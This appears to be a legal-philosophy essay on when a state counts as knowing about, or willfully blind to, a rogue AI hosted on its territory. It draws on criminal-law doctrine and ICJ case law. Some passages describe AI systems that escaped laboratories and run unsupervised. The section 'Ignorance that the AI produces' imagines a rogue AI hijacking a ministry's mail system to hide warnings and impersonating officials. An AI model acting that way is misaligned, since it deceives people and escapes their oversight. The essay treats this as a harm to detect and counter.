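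Under the Model Penal Code, the American Law Institute's template for criminal legislation, a person knows a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it doesn't. The Code has no second condition, so it makes no difference whether he avoided finding out. Sarch (2019), in *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant*, argues that this test is both too broad and too narrow. Suppose a courier thinks there is a 60% chance that his suitcase contains drugs, has no feasible way of checking, and makes no effort to stay ignorant. The Code treats him as knowing about the drugs, although he is only taking a risk. A second courier puts the chance at 30 or 40% and clearly avoids the truth by taking care not to look inside, but the Code doesn't count him as knowing. Robbins (1990), in *The Ostrich Instruction*, also finds the Code's solution unacceptable.

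The second courier would probably not be willfully blind under the Supreme Court's test either, since 30 or 40% is not a high probability. Sarch's own definition requires only "sufficiently serious suspicions", and he suggests that how serious they must be may depend on the harm at stake. That seems sensible for rogue AI, since a one-in-three chance that a data centre houses a system attacking hospitals is a better reason to look inside than a two-in-three chance that its tenant is evading taxes.

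Sarch also counts a deliberate failure to take reasonably available steps as avoidance, while the Supreme Court spoke of "deliberate actions" and "active efforts". The difference matters more for governments than for couriers, because a ministry can often stay ignorant by leaving a letter unanswered. If an official considered checking and decided against it, that decision should count as avoidance, because otherwise the most passive governments would be the hardest to call willfully blind.

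### Recklessness, negligence, incuriosity and deniability

A reckless person knowingly takes a substantial and unjustified risk, whether or not they have avoided learning more about it. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt* describes the case of Marjorie Knoller, a Californian whose two large dogs had been out of control or threatened people and other dogs about 30 times. She admitted that she wasn't strong enough to control them, but she kept walking them unmuzzled through her apartment building until they killed a neighbour. Similarly, a government would be reckless if it thought that a data centre's tenant might well be a rogue AI, had no means of finding out more, and sold the tenant extra electricity anyway.

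A negligent person should have known of the risk but didn't. Sarch gives the example of someone who means to look into a question and then forgets or gets distracted. A government agency might be negligent in the same way if its only investigator changed jobs and left a complaint about strange network traffic in a drawer. Nobody there would have chosen to stay ignorant, though the law may still treat the government as having known, which is called constructive knowledge.

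Mere incuriosity involves no suspicion. A planning officer who approves forty data centres a year and never wonders what runs on them is incurious. Some philosophers would still call certain cases like this "willful". Sarch imagines a host who ought to realize that his salad dressing may contain seafood, but doesn't check because his dislike of an allergic guest has, without his noticing, pushed the possibility out of his mind. Sarch accepts that the term might be used this way in moral criticism, but not in criminal law, where he considers such ignorance a kind of negligence. The narrower use is better for states too, since one could accuse almost any government of unconsciously preferring not to know.

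Plausible deniability depends on what other people can prove, so even someone who knows everything can have it. If a president hears about a rogue AI in a private conversation with his spy chief and nobody takes notes, he can plausibly deny knowing, but he will be lying. A willfully blind president tells the truth when he says he doesn't know. *Contrived Ignorance* (Luban, 1999) describes how criminal defence lawyers keep themselves ignorant. They rarely ask clients whether they did it. They ask what evidence the police have, keep their questions narrow, and cut off a client who seems too eager to confess. According to Luban, they do this to preserve deniability.

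### Are the willfully blind as culpable as those who know?

Courts let willful blindness stand in for knowledge mainly because they think the two are equally culpable. *Global-Tech* calls this the traditional rationale and says little in its defence. Sarch fills in more of the argument with a theory on which an action is culpable to the extent that it shows too little regard for the interests of others that the law protects. Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

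1. A person who knowingly does something harmful goes ahead despite being aware of the facts that make it wrong, and so shows very little regard for the people it harms.
2. A person who seriously suspects the same facts, could reasonably check them and deliberately doesn't, shows just as little regard for those people when he goes ahead.
3. People whose actions show equally little regard for others are equally culpable.
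4. So the willfully blind person is as culpable as the person who knows.
5. Courts may treat equally culpable people alike, even where a law mentions only knowledge.
6. So willful blindness may stand in for knowledge.

Most objections are to the second premise. A willfully blind person takes a risk he is aware of, which makes him reckless, and the legal theorists Alexander and Ferzan think the typical case is only recklessness. Criminal law normally treats recklessness as less culpable than knowledge. Sarch agrees that the willfully blind are at least reckless, but thinks a deliberate refusal to check can make them as culpable as people who know. As Webster quotes him in *How to Theorise about the Criminal Law*, he claims they are equally culpable only where the ignorance involves "a sufficiently culpable breach of the duty to reasonably inform oneself".

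Some people have good reasons not to ask. Justice Kennedy, dissenting in *Global-Tech*, doubted that a lawyer who avoids learning that his client is lying in court is as culpable as one who knowingly arranges the lie. Hellman (2009), in *Willfully Blind for Good Reason*, defends lawyers and doctors who avoid learning whether their clients and patients are telling the truth. She concludes that contrived ignorance is culpable only when the decision to stay ignorant is unjustified. This seems right, and Sarch's restricted claim is probably consistent with her examples, because someone who is justified in not asking hasn't culpably breached a duty to ask.

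It may also matter what the person would have done if he had known, a counterfactual approach associated with Luban. Two drug couriers might both refuse to look in their suitcases, even though one would have handed the drugs to the police and the other would have delivered them anyway. The first seems to have somewhat more regard for other people, but a court could rarely tell them apart. Some US appeals courts look at motive instead and require that the defendant stayed ignorant in order to have a defence if prosecuted. Sarch rejects that requirement, and it would be too narrow for governments, which may care much more about losing revenue than about losing a court case.

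Kennedy also attacked the fifth premise. "Willful blindness is not knowledge," he wrote, and judges shouldn't widen a statute by analogy, even if they think the two are equally blameworthy. Robbins makes a similar complaint on behalf of legislatures. The majority replied that the doctrine had a long history and wide acceptance among federal judges, which doesn't really answer the objection. Sarch's reply is better. He observes that if ignorance always excused people, they would have an incentive to commit their crimes in ignorance. That is a reason to have the doctrine even if the willfully blind are slightly less culpable than those who know.

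Kennedy also thought the doctrine was unnecessary, because the facts that show someone avoided the truth are often good evidence that he already knew it. Webster notes that English law plausibly uses willful ignorance only as evidence of knowledge. She criticizes Sarch for assuming from the start that the American doctrine and the courts' rationale for it are broadly right, since a philosopher who started from English law might have defended something quite different.

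The argument may also apply too broadly, because if equal culpability is all that counts, it shouldn't matter whether the ignorance was willful. Sarch accepts this in an earlier article, *Beyond Willful Ignorance*, and argues that courts are committed to treating some egregious reckless ignorance as knowledge too. If the same reasoning applied to states, a badly run government could be treated the same as one that schemed to avoid knowing.

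The equal-culpability argument is fairly convincing when someone has a strong suspicion, an easy way to check and no good reason not to, and when a great deal of harm is at stake. It gets weaker with each condition that is missing.

### Carrying the idea over to states

In *Intelligence Sharing in Multinational Military Operations and Complicity under International Law*, Milanovic (2021) examines whether a state that shares intelligence with an ally becomes complicit if the ally uses it to, for example, torture a prisoner. He doesn't consider a state's lack of a mind a serious obstacle to saying that it knows something. Lawyers mean that a person acting on the state's behalf knows it, much as they do with companies. The main rule, Article 16 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, doesn't cover a host state's aid to a rogue AI, but it is a useful model because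 lawyers have argued about exactly what an accomplice state has to know.

The text of Article 16 requires "knowledge of the circumstances", while the Commission's commentary says that the state must intend to facilitate the wrongful act. Scholars are split between these two standards. Milanovic thinks this is a false choice because culpability runs along a continuum. The most culpable state helps in order to facilitate the wrong. A slightly less culpable one has no such purpose but helps despite being practically certain that its help will facilitate the wrong, which many legal systems count as a form of intent. A state that accepts a mere risk is less culpable than that, and one that should have known but didn't is less culpable again.

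Milanovic would hold the first two responsible under Article 16, but not the others. The article applies to every kind of international obligation, including those on trade and investment, and he thinks that holding states responsible for mere risks would deter a lot of useful cooperation. He makes an exception for a state that lacks practical certainty only because it purposely avoided information that would have made it practically certain. He would treat that state as if it had been practically certain, because its purpose of avoiding the truth makes up for the missing knowledge.

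Milanovic distinguishes willful blindness from two other things that lawyers call by the same name. Sometimes a court infers from the evidence that officials did know, as the International Court of Justice did in *Corfu Channel* when it found that Albania must have known about mines in its waters. That is ordinary proof of knowledge and needs no special doctrine. At other times a court imposes a duty to investigate and holds the defendant responsible for not investigating. Milanovic regards that as negligence and rejects it as a general basis for complicity.

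On the stricter view, complicity requires actual knowledge, and some lawyers in the intent camp think even that is not enough. Supporters of the stricter view can cite the International Court of Justice's 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia, which held that an accomplice must at least have acted knowingly. Belgrade had given the Bosnian Serb forces a great deal of aid and was aware of a serious risk of genocide, but there was no proof that it was "clearly aware" that genocide was about to happen or under way. The Court therefore found Belgrade responsible for failing to prevent the genocide but not for complicity. The judgment doesn't settle whether willful blindness is enough for complicity, because the Court made no finding that Belgrade had deliberately avoided the truth.

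Supporters of the strict view can add that willful blindness comes from a single legal tradition, the common law, whose judges disagree about it. Kennedy's objection also has more force here than it had in a patent case, because international law depends heavily on the consent of the states it binds. Milanovic concedes that his argument is normative and that state practice is too thin to support firm conclusions about customary law. The strict view is therefore the safer description of current law, but Milanovic's view is the better proposal, because a government shouldn't be able to avoid responsibility by refusing to look at the evidence. In practice the two views may often lead to the same result, because a court can infer knowledge from evasive behaviour, as it did with Albania.

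Milanovic's version is narrower than the *Global-Tech* test in that he counts avoidance only if the missing information would have produced practical certainty. The incidents of 2026 suggest that such certainty may be hard to get about an AI agent. If an honest inspection would have left the host government just as unsure, Milanovic would not treat the government as knowing, however carefully it avoided the inspection, but it could still be willfully blind under *Global-Tech*.

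The moral argument applies to states with some changes. A government has a stronger duty to find out what is happening on its territory than a courier has to look in his suitcase, because usually nobody else may lawfully send inspectors. But it may also have better reasons not to look, since searching every private server would find more rogue AIs but would also mean spying on everyone. A government that refuses to search without a warrant, and applies that rule to all data centres, would probably be excused under Hellman's test.

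Accusers should be careful as well. Milanovic cites experiments in which most people judged a side effect intentional when it was harmful but not when it was beneficial. A country that has just suffered an attack by a rogue AI may well mistake the host state's disorganization for deliberate avoidance.

### Why a government would rather not know

The most obvious reason to avoid knowing is money. A data centre pays wages, taxes and electricity bills, whoever its tenant is. Sarch quotes Jed Rakoff, an American judge, who wondered whether senior bankers before the 2008 crash failed to ask about growing evidence of mortgage fraud because they didn't want to know the answer. A finance ministry could easily prefer not to ask about a tenant that pays on time.

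Knowledge also brings duties. The duty in *Corfu Channel* covers only what a state knowingly allows, so a government that doesn't know can argue that it has done nothing wrong. Domestically, the police may have to open a case once they confirm a crime, a regulator may have to suspend a licence, and a minister may have to tell parliament. These steps are expensive or embarrassing, and acting against a capable AI may be dangerous. A state usually has to do much less about an unconfirmed suspicion.

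A government that has avoided finding out can also deny knowledge truthfully. Its ambassadors need no cover story, and foreign spies who read its messages will find nobody discussing how to manage the AI. But somebody had to decide not to look, and that decision may leave evidence, such as a cancelled inspection, an odd instruction to staff or an annoyed inspector willing to talk. Part of the dispute over Abbottabad is whether officials left reports unexamined because they preferred not to know.

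Unlike a government that knowingly tolerates a rogue AI, one that refuses to confirm the AI's presence can't bargain with it, monitor whether it is getting into the power grid, or ask allies to help remove it. Willful blindness should therefore appeal most to a government that expects the harm to fall on foreigners. It may also appeal to a minister who expects to leave office before anything goes wrong. If other states punish knowingly hosting a rogue AI much more severely than ignorance, both have another reason not to find out.

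### The exempted data centre

Suppose a data centre earns more foreign currency than any other business in a small country. In March, another country's cyber agency warns the ministry in charge that an AI that escaped from a laboratory the previous autumn appears to be running there. The agency believes nobody controls the AI, and nobody can trace the directors of the company that rents the servers. Inspectors are due in April. The minister reads the warning, tells her deputy it is probably right, and exempts the centre from inspection for two years. She also tells her staff not to send her any more letters about it. The AI is in fact there, and the inspectors would have found records showing that it had been running for months with no human in charge.

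The minister meets both conditions of the *Global-Tech* test. Her remark to the deputy shows that she believes there is a high probability that the AI is present and that nobody controls it. The exemption and the instruction to her staff are deliberate steps to avoid confirming this, and their timing makes an innocent explanation unlikely. The case also meets Milanovic's further requirement, because the inspection would have settled the question.

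The table below changes one fact at a time and leaves everything else the same.

| Changed fact | Is the ministry willfully blind? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry granted the exemption in January, before the warning | Not in January | It suspected nothing then, but it becomes willfully blind if it decides to keep the exemption in March so as not to find out. |
| The warning went to a mailbox that nobody reads | No | The minister had no suspicion, so the ministry was at most negligent. |
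| The minister sincerely took the warning for a rival country's attempt to damage the business | No | She didn't believe it. The Model Penal Code would excuse her for the same reason. |
| She let the inspectors in but told them to check only the fire alarms | Yes | She arranged an inspection that could not answer the question, much as Pentalpha did with its lawyer. |
| The servers held only a cryptocurrency mine | Probably not | There was no rogue AI to be blind to, although she behaved just as badly. |

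The case would be harder to judge if the minister put the chance at one in three. She would probably not meet the Supreme Court's first condition, but she could meet Sarch's, given how much harm a rogue AI might do. A government in that position suspects that the AI is there and has deliberately avoided finding out, so it seems right to call the government willfully blind, even if an American court would not.

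The warning might also have been vague. In 2014, US prosecutors charged the delivery company FedEx with shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated warnings from the authorities. The prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial without giving a reason. According to Just Security, the judge had asked to hear from two drug enforcement agents who had been in regular contact with FedEx but had never told it to stop shipping for any online pharmacy. If the foreign agency had not named a building, and its officials had kept meeting the minister without raising the matter, she could argue that she never strongly believed the AI was there. A state that wants to prevent this defence should say exactly where it thinks the AI is and ask for an answer.

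The minister might have had a good reason for the exemption. Perhaps the centre also ran the country's hospital systems, and the inspectors would have had to shut it down. If that was her real reason, she was not trying to avoid the truth. But that reason would justify a delay or a different kind of inspection much more easily than a two-year exemption, and it wouldn't explain why she refused to receive any more letters.

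If the country's inspectors lacked the skill to tell a rogue AI from an ordinary customer, the inspection would not have settled whether the customer was one, and Milanovic would not treat the ministry as knowing. It would be odd to call this a simple case of inability, since the ministry did try to avoid the truth, but the exemption made no difference to what its inspectors could have found out. It therefore matters whether the ministry could have asked the foreign agency for expert help, which would have given it a way to check.

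Finally, suppose the agency had attached conclusive proof to its warning and the minister had read it before signing. She would then have known about the AI. If she had done nothing, her government would have been tolerating it. But by exempting the centre, she would have knowingly helped the AI avoid inspectors, making her government an active partner. The AI would have received the same protection as in the original case.

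## Inability to detect, and when a state is to blame for it

In a case of inability, a government doesn't know about a rogue AI because it lacks the means to detect it. It may be as much a victim as the AI's targets are, but it can lack the means for quite different reasons, and some of them are better excuses than others:

1. It could not have known. No reasonable effort would have revealed the AI.
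2. It never built the means. A reasonable effort would have revealed the AI, but the country has nobody to make that effort, because the government is poor or because the question never came up.
3. It chose not to build the means. The government considered them, could have afforded them and decided against them.

The same government can pass through all three within a few years. In 2024 a small country might have had no realistic way to detect an AI running on rented servers. The escapes of 2026 gave it a reason to hire somebody who could, though it may not have got round to it. If its cyber office then asks for four analysts and the cabinet refuses, the government's ignorance is partly its own decision.

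### Choosing not to have the means

Byman counts governments as passive sponsors of terrorism if they chose not to develop the capacity to stop it. According to the Wilson Center, he also wants a new legal consensus that puts the burden on governments to know what happens on their territory.

The governments Byman studied knew about the groups they failed to stop, whereas a government without detection equipment may not suspect any particular AI. This matters because willful blindness requires believing that a fact probably exists and deliberately avoiding learning it. A cabinet that refuses to fund the four analysts because it needs the money for hospitals is not willfully blind. But if the finance minister argues that the analysts would surely find something, and that the government would then have to close its most profitable data centre, the refusal looks like willful blindness, even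 though nobody has identified a particular AI.

Many real cases would fall between these two. A cabinet might think it quite possible that a rogue AI is running somewhere in the country, have no idea where, and be content not to find out. It seems wrong to require suspicion about a particular server, because a state is responsible for its whole territory. But if a vague suspicion were enough, one could accuse every government that cuts its cyber budget, since almost any government could have such a suspicion after the incidents of 2026. A government's reason for refusing to look is a better guide than how specific its suspicion was. For example, it would suggest willful blindness if the tax office already used electricity records to find unlicensed cryptocurrency mines and the cabinet forbade anyone to use the same records to look for AI.

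### When a state should have known

A government that is not willfully blind may still be to blame for its ignorance. Due diligence is a state's duty to take reasonable steps, within its means, to stop its territory being used to harm other states. Constructive knowledge, which means that the state should have known about the harm even if it did not, can trigger this duty. Due diligence then determines how much the state has to do.

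In Bosnia's case against Serbia over the massacres at Srebrenica in July 1995, the International Court of Justice (2007) held that a state's duty to prevent genocide begins as soon as it learns, or "should normally have learned", of a serious risk. In the Court's view, the leaders in Belgrade could hardly have been unaware of the risk, because they knew how deeply the Bosnian Serbs and the Muslims around Srebrenica hated each other. The European Union's negotiator, Carl Bildt, had also told President Milošević in Belgrade of his serious concern.

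Once the duty has begun, a state must use all the means reasonably available to it, but it doesn't have to succeed. How much it must do depends on its capacity to influence the people involved, which varies with distance, political and other ties, and what international law allows. Serbia had close political, military and financial links with the Bosnian Serb forces, but it took no initiative to prevent the killings and claimed to have been powerless. The Court found that claim hard to reconcile with Serbia's known influence.

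The Court also held that a state cannot defend itself by showing that its efforts would have failed, because several states that each did their part might have succeeded together. Many states hosting a rogue AI will be tempted to use this defense. A government makes much the same excuse when it declines to wipe one copy of an AI on the grounds that twenty-nine other countries have copies too.

The judgment is less helpful to victims in other ways. A state breaches the duty only if the genocide actually happens, so by analogy a government that ignored warnings about an AI would not be in breach until the AI did some harm. The remedy may also be small. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007) explains that Serbia owed no financial compensation for failing to prevent the genocide, because nobody could show with enough certainty that its efforts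 would have averted it. Bosnia got a declaration that Serbia had broken its obligation. The victim of an AI with copies in many countries would have the same trouble proving that action by one host would have prevented the harm.

The Court limited its ruling to the Genocide Convention and declined to say whether states have a general duty to prevent wrongs by others. Serbia also had long-standing ties to the forces responsible, while a state hosting a rogue AI may never have dealt with it. The part of the judgment about Ratko Mladić, a Bosnian Serb general whom an international tribunal had indicted for genocide, is closer to the problem of detection. There was plentiful information that he was living in Serbia, and the Court found Serbia in breach because it wasn't doing what it reasonably could to find out exactly where he was and arrest him.

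Serbia's duty to look for Mladić came from specific agreements to cooperate with the tribunal, and everyone knew whom to look for. No treaty obliges states to search for rogue AIs. But the same reasoning applies to a government that has been warned about a particular system in a particular city. Not knowing the address is no excuse if an ordinary inquiry would have revealed it.

### Rebels in remote terrain

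The Court had been more forgiving of a much weaker state two years earlier. In 2005 the International Court of Justice rejected Uganda's complaint that Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, had tolerated Ugandan rebels who were attacking across the border from its territory. The border region was mountainous and more than 1,500 kilometres from the capital, and by Uganda's own account the central government had been almost entirely absent from it during President Mobutu's 32 years in power. Rebels against Zaire also operated there, and neither country could stop either group. The Court therefore could not conclude that Zaire's inaction amounted to toleration. After Mobutu fell in 1997, the two governments took joint action against the rebels and still failed to end their activities, which suggests that the rebels really were hard to stop.

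One judge, Tomka (2005), disagreed in *Declaration of Judge Tomka*, arguing that neither difficult terrain nor the absence of government makes a state's duty of vigilance any less strict. If they did, he wrote, a neighbour under attack would have been justified in stepping in to end the attacks itself. In his view, harm to a neighbour creates a presumption of breach, which the state can rebut by showing that it made all good efforts to prevent the harm. Congo had offered no credible evidence that Zaire made such efforts.

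Tomka was right to ask what Zaire had tried. The majority accepted that Zaire couldn't have stopped the rebels, but Zaire had partly caused the lack of government in the region, and a state can make some effort even where it can't succeed. Two years later, in the Bosnia case, the Court treated the likely failure of a state's efforts as irrelevant.

His presumption is harder to apply to detection. Both sides agreed that the rebels were in Zaire, and Zaire knew it, so the dispute was about inability to act. A government that can't detect a rogue AI doesn't know there is anything to act against. If harm alone created a presumption against every state whose computers the AI used, an AI spread over thirty countries would leave thirty governments presumed at fault until they proved otherwise. Kreuzer (2024), in *The Harm Prevention Rule in Cyberspace*, accepts that states can have a duty to have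 known about cyber harm but rejects any rebuttable presumption that they knew. The Court similarly said in *Corfu Channel* that control over territory does not by itself show that a state knew what was happening there.

The two approaches can be combined. Nobody should presume that a host knew about a rogue AI merely because the AI ran there. But once a host receives a credible warning, it seems fair to expect it to show what it did in response, because it has the records and the victim doesn't.

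### How much a poor state has to do

Kreuzer describes due diligence in cyberspace as a binding duty whose demands depend on a state's capacity. This is fair to poor countries, but it gives states an incentive to stay incapable so that they owe less. The obvious remedy is to judge a state by the capacity it could reasonably afford rather than the capacity it has. Never having hired anyone to investigate data centres would then be a fairly good excuse for a poor country but no excuse for a rich one.

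In the Bosnia judgment, the Court said that states differ greatly in their capacity to influence events, but it didn't say whether constructive knowledge should also vary, so that a poor state "should normally" learn less than a rich one. Some allowance seems unavoidable, since a ministry with two computer specialists can't learn what a large intelligence agency can. But if the allowance has no limit, the poorest states could never have constructive knowledge of anything.

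A low minimum standard for all states would help. Kreuzer considers whether due diligence requires states to set up computer emergency response teams and contact points for other countries, and regards the standard for such institutions as still evolving. For rogue AI, the minimum might be a monitored contact point, an official with the legal power to inspect a data centre, and a request for foreign help when local inspectors lack the skill. None of this is expensive. A government that leaves warnings in an unread mailbox would fall short of this minimum, and the law could reasonably treat it as having known what they contained.

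Poor countries could object that they didn't create the problem. American companies built the models in most of the known incidents of 2026, and a small country might ask why it should pay to find them. This is a good argument for sharing the cost, and for making the country where an AI was developed warn others as soon as it learns of an escape. Kreuzer sees the beginnings of a duty to notify other states of cyber risks but notes that states are reluctant to commit to one. If a host had no warning because the developer's government kept the escape secret, it has a strong defence against that government in particular.

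### From cyberspace to AI

The nearest thing to an international rule on hosting comes from UN discussions of cyber security. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts involving information technology. This norm is voluntary, and Kreuzer criticizes the group's reports for language that urges states to act without clearly obliging them to. A later UN group said in 2021 that states are not expected to monitor everything on their networks under the norm, and that a state that lacks the capacity to respond may seek help from others.

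The word "knowingly" protects a government that didn't know, but it is less clear whether it protects one that should have known, since the norm doesn't mention constructive knowledge. The norm also may not cover an attack by an AI that serves no state because, strictly speaking, only a state (or an international organization) can commit an internationally wrongful act. This gap matters more for AI than for human hackers working for a foreign government. The older principle in *Corfu Channel* is wider because it concerns acts "contrary to the rights of other States", whoever commits them.

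Governments could close this gap if they wanted to. China's president, Xi Jinping, said in 2015 that no state should "connive at" cyber activities that undermine other countries' security, a standard that would cover toleration as well as active help. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) reports that a new UN body for such questions, the Global Mechanism, began work in 2026. The body may be slow to produce clearer rules because the United States has opposed giving it a dedicated group on international law.

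Some lawyers want duties that apply before anyone can prove a danger. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states already have a legal obligation to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. It bases this obligation on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious and irreversible harm, and on the right to life, which requires states to protect people as well as not to kill them. The paper acknowledges that experts disagree about how likely extinction is and that the exact legal content of the precautionary principle is disputed.

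Their argument is about regulating AI development, but it could also support a duty to detect rogue AI. If governments must take precautions before they are certain of a danger, a rich government would struggle to justify having no way to discover that the danger had arrived. Rules for developers don't fill this gap. Druzin and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act requires a means of safely switching off certain systems but doesn't address the risk that a system escapes human control. However, the argument has no obvious stopping point. The same fear of an irreversible catastrophe could justify searching every computer in the country, and a duty that demands mass surveillance would be a bad one. Due diligence avoids this by requiring only reasonable steps, though some rogue AIs will go undetected as a result.

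### Large data centres and rented computers

Which steps are reasonable depends heavily on the size of the deployment. A large data centre leaves records in several public offices, so its government can seldom claim that it couldn't have known the building was there. The government can still claim it didn't know that the tenant was an AI nobody controlled. But officials could have used the records to work out whom to ask and where, so a government that never asked may be at fault even if nobody warned it.

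A small deployment on rented computers gives a government much less evidence. It shares machines with thousands of ordinary customers and adds almost nothing to the electricity bill. The cloud company can see who is paying and how much computing they use, but it often doesn't know what the software is for. The government knows only what the company reports, and the company may be based in another country. Even OpenAI took days to notice its own models' escape, and a government with no access to the system would usually do worse.

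Reasonable effort against small deployments would therefore consist mostly of general rules, such as requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, as banks do, and to report signs of serious abuse. A government that has such rules and still misses a small AI probably could not have known about it. But if another country warns the government and names the cloud company and the account, an official can find out in a day or two what the company knows. Whether the host state is to blame for a small deployment will therefore depend almost entirely on what it did after it received a warning.

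Australia's experience suggests that even a capable state can take months to learn of an AI incident. One occurred in June 2026 at the online portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and the government learned of it only in September. Australia is a rich country with an experienced cyber agency, the portal was its own, and as the victim it had strong reason to want to know. A state hosting a rogue AI would have to look at private computers as well as its own, and it has less reason to look if the AI is harming only foreigners. Three months of silence from a host is therefore weak evidence that it was choosing not to find out.

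The incident is a reason not to assume that a government with good spies and engineers must have seen an AI on its territory. It doesn't show that Australia could not have known, since a capable government can also be careless. A state's wealth and skill raise the standard it must meet, but they are much weaker evidence of what it knew.

### Ignorance that the AI produces

A government with good inspectors and plenty of equipment could also fail to detect a rogue AI because the AI controls what officials hear. Suppose a ministry uses an AI system to sort its incoming mail and summarize security reports. A rogue AI that gained control of that system could stop foreign warnings about itself from reaching the minister. Or it might give a trusted adviser convincing evidence that the warnings are a rival country's propaganda.

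This case still counts as inability, because the government doesn't know and hasn't avoided finding out. It has paid for means of detection and believes they work, but they don't. The case differs from one in which a government supplies a rogue AI believing it is an obedient tool, because here the minister may never have heard of the AI.

Whether such a state should have known depends on how easily one system could mislead it. A ministry that routes every warning through a single AI, with no person reading the originals, has taken an obvious risk, at least since the incidents of 2026. "Should normally have learned" could fairly mean what the ministry would have learned with a second channel, such as a duty officer foreign agencies can phone. If the ministry had that channel and the AI deceived the officer too, for instance by imitating a foreign colleague's voice, it is much harder to see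 what the ministry did wrong.

The government's position changes if it begins to doubt what its AI system tells it. A foreign ambassador might ask the minister in person why nobody has answered five letters. If the minister sends someone to look for the letters, the deception may soon end. If she asks the same AI system whether there were any letters, accepts its answer and lets the matter drop, she may only be naive. But if she already suspects that the system is compromised and asks it because she expects a reassuring reply, she is willfully blind, even though the AI began the deception.

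If a rogue AI is deceiving its host state, other states can warn the host without relying on its own channels, which the AI may have compromised. They can deliver the warning by hand to more than one official, with evidence that the host's engineers can check on machines the AI has never had access to. This would help an honest government discover the deception, and make it much harder for a government that already knew about the AI to claim later that it had been deceived.

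## Whose knowledge counts as the state's knowledge

The four degrees of complicity depend on what "the state" knows, but a state consists of many offices, and one of them may know about a rogue AI that the rest have never heard of. There are four plausible answers to the question of whose knowledge counts. The state might know:

- what its leaders know
- what any of its officials knows
- what the agency responsible for the matter knows
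- what its offices would know if they pooled their files

These answers give different results in the following cases.

A provincial police officer inspects a warehouse full of servers, and the manager admits that nobody controls the AI running on them. The officer takes a monthly bribe and reports that the warehouse is empty.

**The secret unit.** An intelligence unit finds a rogue AI and pays its electricity bills in exchange for stolen foreign documents. The unit hides this from the rest of the government.

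An energy regulator knows that a company runs servers in a certain building. A financial crime office knows that an AI controls the company and that no human controls the AI, but does not know where its computers are. Neither office has seen the other's file.

| Whose knowledge counts | Bribed officer | Secret unit | Two agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leaders' | The state doesn't know | The state doesn't know | The state doesn't know |
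| Any official's | It knows | It knows | It doesn't know |
| The responsible agency's | It knows if such inspections are the police's job | It knows if the unit is responsible for such threats | It doesn't know |
| The pooled files' | It doesn't know, because the officer's file is false | It knows, if the pool includes secret files | It knows |

When people ask whether a country knew something, they usually mean whether its leaders knew, since leaders can change its policy. But if only leaders' knowledge counts, a state can spend public money on a rogue AI without "knowing" about it, and subordinates have a good reason to keep the president ignorant. It may also be unclear who the leaders are, as in a country whose army ignores its president.

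Counting any official's knowledge has the opposite problem. A state with a million employees would count as knowing almost everything that happens on its territory, including things known only to employees whose jobs have nothing to do with AI. Counting only the responsible agency's knowledge is a sensible compromise for well-established threats, but many governments may not have made anyone responsible for rogue AI, and a government could avoid knowing by never assigning the job. Pooling is the only answer that covers the two agencies, but it credits the state with knowledge that no person has.

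### Whether knowledge follows the rule for acts

International law is much clearer about whose acts count as the state's than about whose knowledge does. Article 4, under which a state answers for its organs, applies to an organ "whatever position it holds in the organization of the State". The International Law Commission explains in its commentary that this includes junior and local officials. Claims commissions after the Second World War consistently treated the acts of mayors and police officers as acts of their states. Many countries treat their ministries as separate legal persons, but a state can't use such divisions to escape international responsibility.

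Article 7 also covers organs that disobey orders, so the secret unit's payments count as the state's even if the president had forbidden all contact with rogue AIs. Healey's scale for cyber attacks similarly has a step for state forces that attack without their leaders' approval.

The bribed officer's acts count as the state's only if he acted in an apparently official capacity. His corrupt motive makes no difference, according to the Commission. The commentary cites the *Mallén* case between Mexico and the United States, in which a claims commission attributed an official's abuse of his position to his state, but not a private act by the same official. By this standard, the false inspection report is the state's act, because the officer filed it as part of his job. If he had rented the AI his garage, that would probably have been a private act.

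Articles 4 and 7 apply to "conduct", meaning actions and omissions, and don't mention knowledge. According to the Commission, whether knowledge matters depends on the obligation. A state breaches some obligations only if the "relevant State organs or agents" knew or intended something, and others regardless of what they knew. The commentary gives no general test for which organs are relevant.

In Milanovic's view, a state knows what a person acting on its behalf knows, whatever that person's rank, which makes the test fairly simple. An intelligence agent's knowledge counts even if his superiors don't share it and the country's leaders want the opposite of what he wants. The knowledge of the people who decide on the conduct or carry it out matters most.

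On this view, knowledge counts as the state's under much the same rule as acts do, but it has to be connected to the act. The members of the secret unit know what they are paying for, so the state is knowingly helping the AI even if its president is unaware of it. Suppose instead that a state utility supplies the AI without knowing what it is, and an intelligence officer elsewhere knows about the AI but gives it nothing. Nobody has knowingly helped, so it would be misleading to combine the utility's act with the officer's knowledge and call the state a partner.

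Toleration is harder to attribute to a state because it consists of doing nothing, which is what almost everyone in the state did. A reasonable extension of Milanovic's test would count the knowledge of officials who could have acted against the AI, or whose job required them to report it to someone who could. The intelligence officer's knowledge would probably count, while the army cook's wouldn't.

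The bribed officer also meets the test, since he knew about the AI and protected it. His knowledge counts as the state's, but the state is answerable here only for what he did. This does not mean that helping the AI was national policy.

An arbitration against Kenya is a possible precedent for treating the policeman's knowledge as his alone. In ICSID's *World Duty Free Co Ltd v. The Republic of Kenya* (2006), a company sued Kenya for breaching a 1989 lease agreement. The company had obtained the contract by paying President Moi a $2 million bribe (Kendra and Coleman, 2018, *How Far Do Tribunals Have a Duty to Investigate Corruption*). The tribunal dismissed the claim. It found no "warrant at English or Kenyan law for attributing knowledge to the state" when the state's own officer had taken the bribe (quoted in Khvalei's 2017 slides on the case), even though that officer was the president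 and Kenya had never tried to prosecute him.

The award, which did not treat the president's knowledge of a bribe as Kenya's, is a weak reason to excuse a host state for what its policeman knew. The tribunal was applying English and Kenyan law on this point, and the law of state responsibility may differ. The party that stood to gain from attributing the knowledge to Kenya had also paid the bribe, whereas the foreign victim of a rogue AI has bribed nobody. The host state also gave the policeman his powers and was supposed to supervise him. The award does support the more modest point that an official who deceives his own government has wronged it too, and that his superiors may deserve little blame.

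### Adding up what employees know

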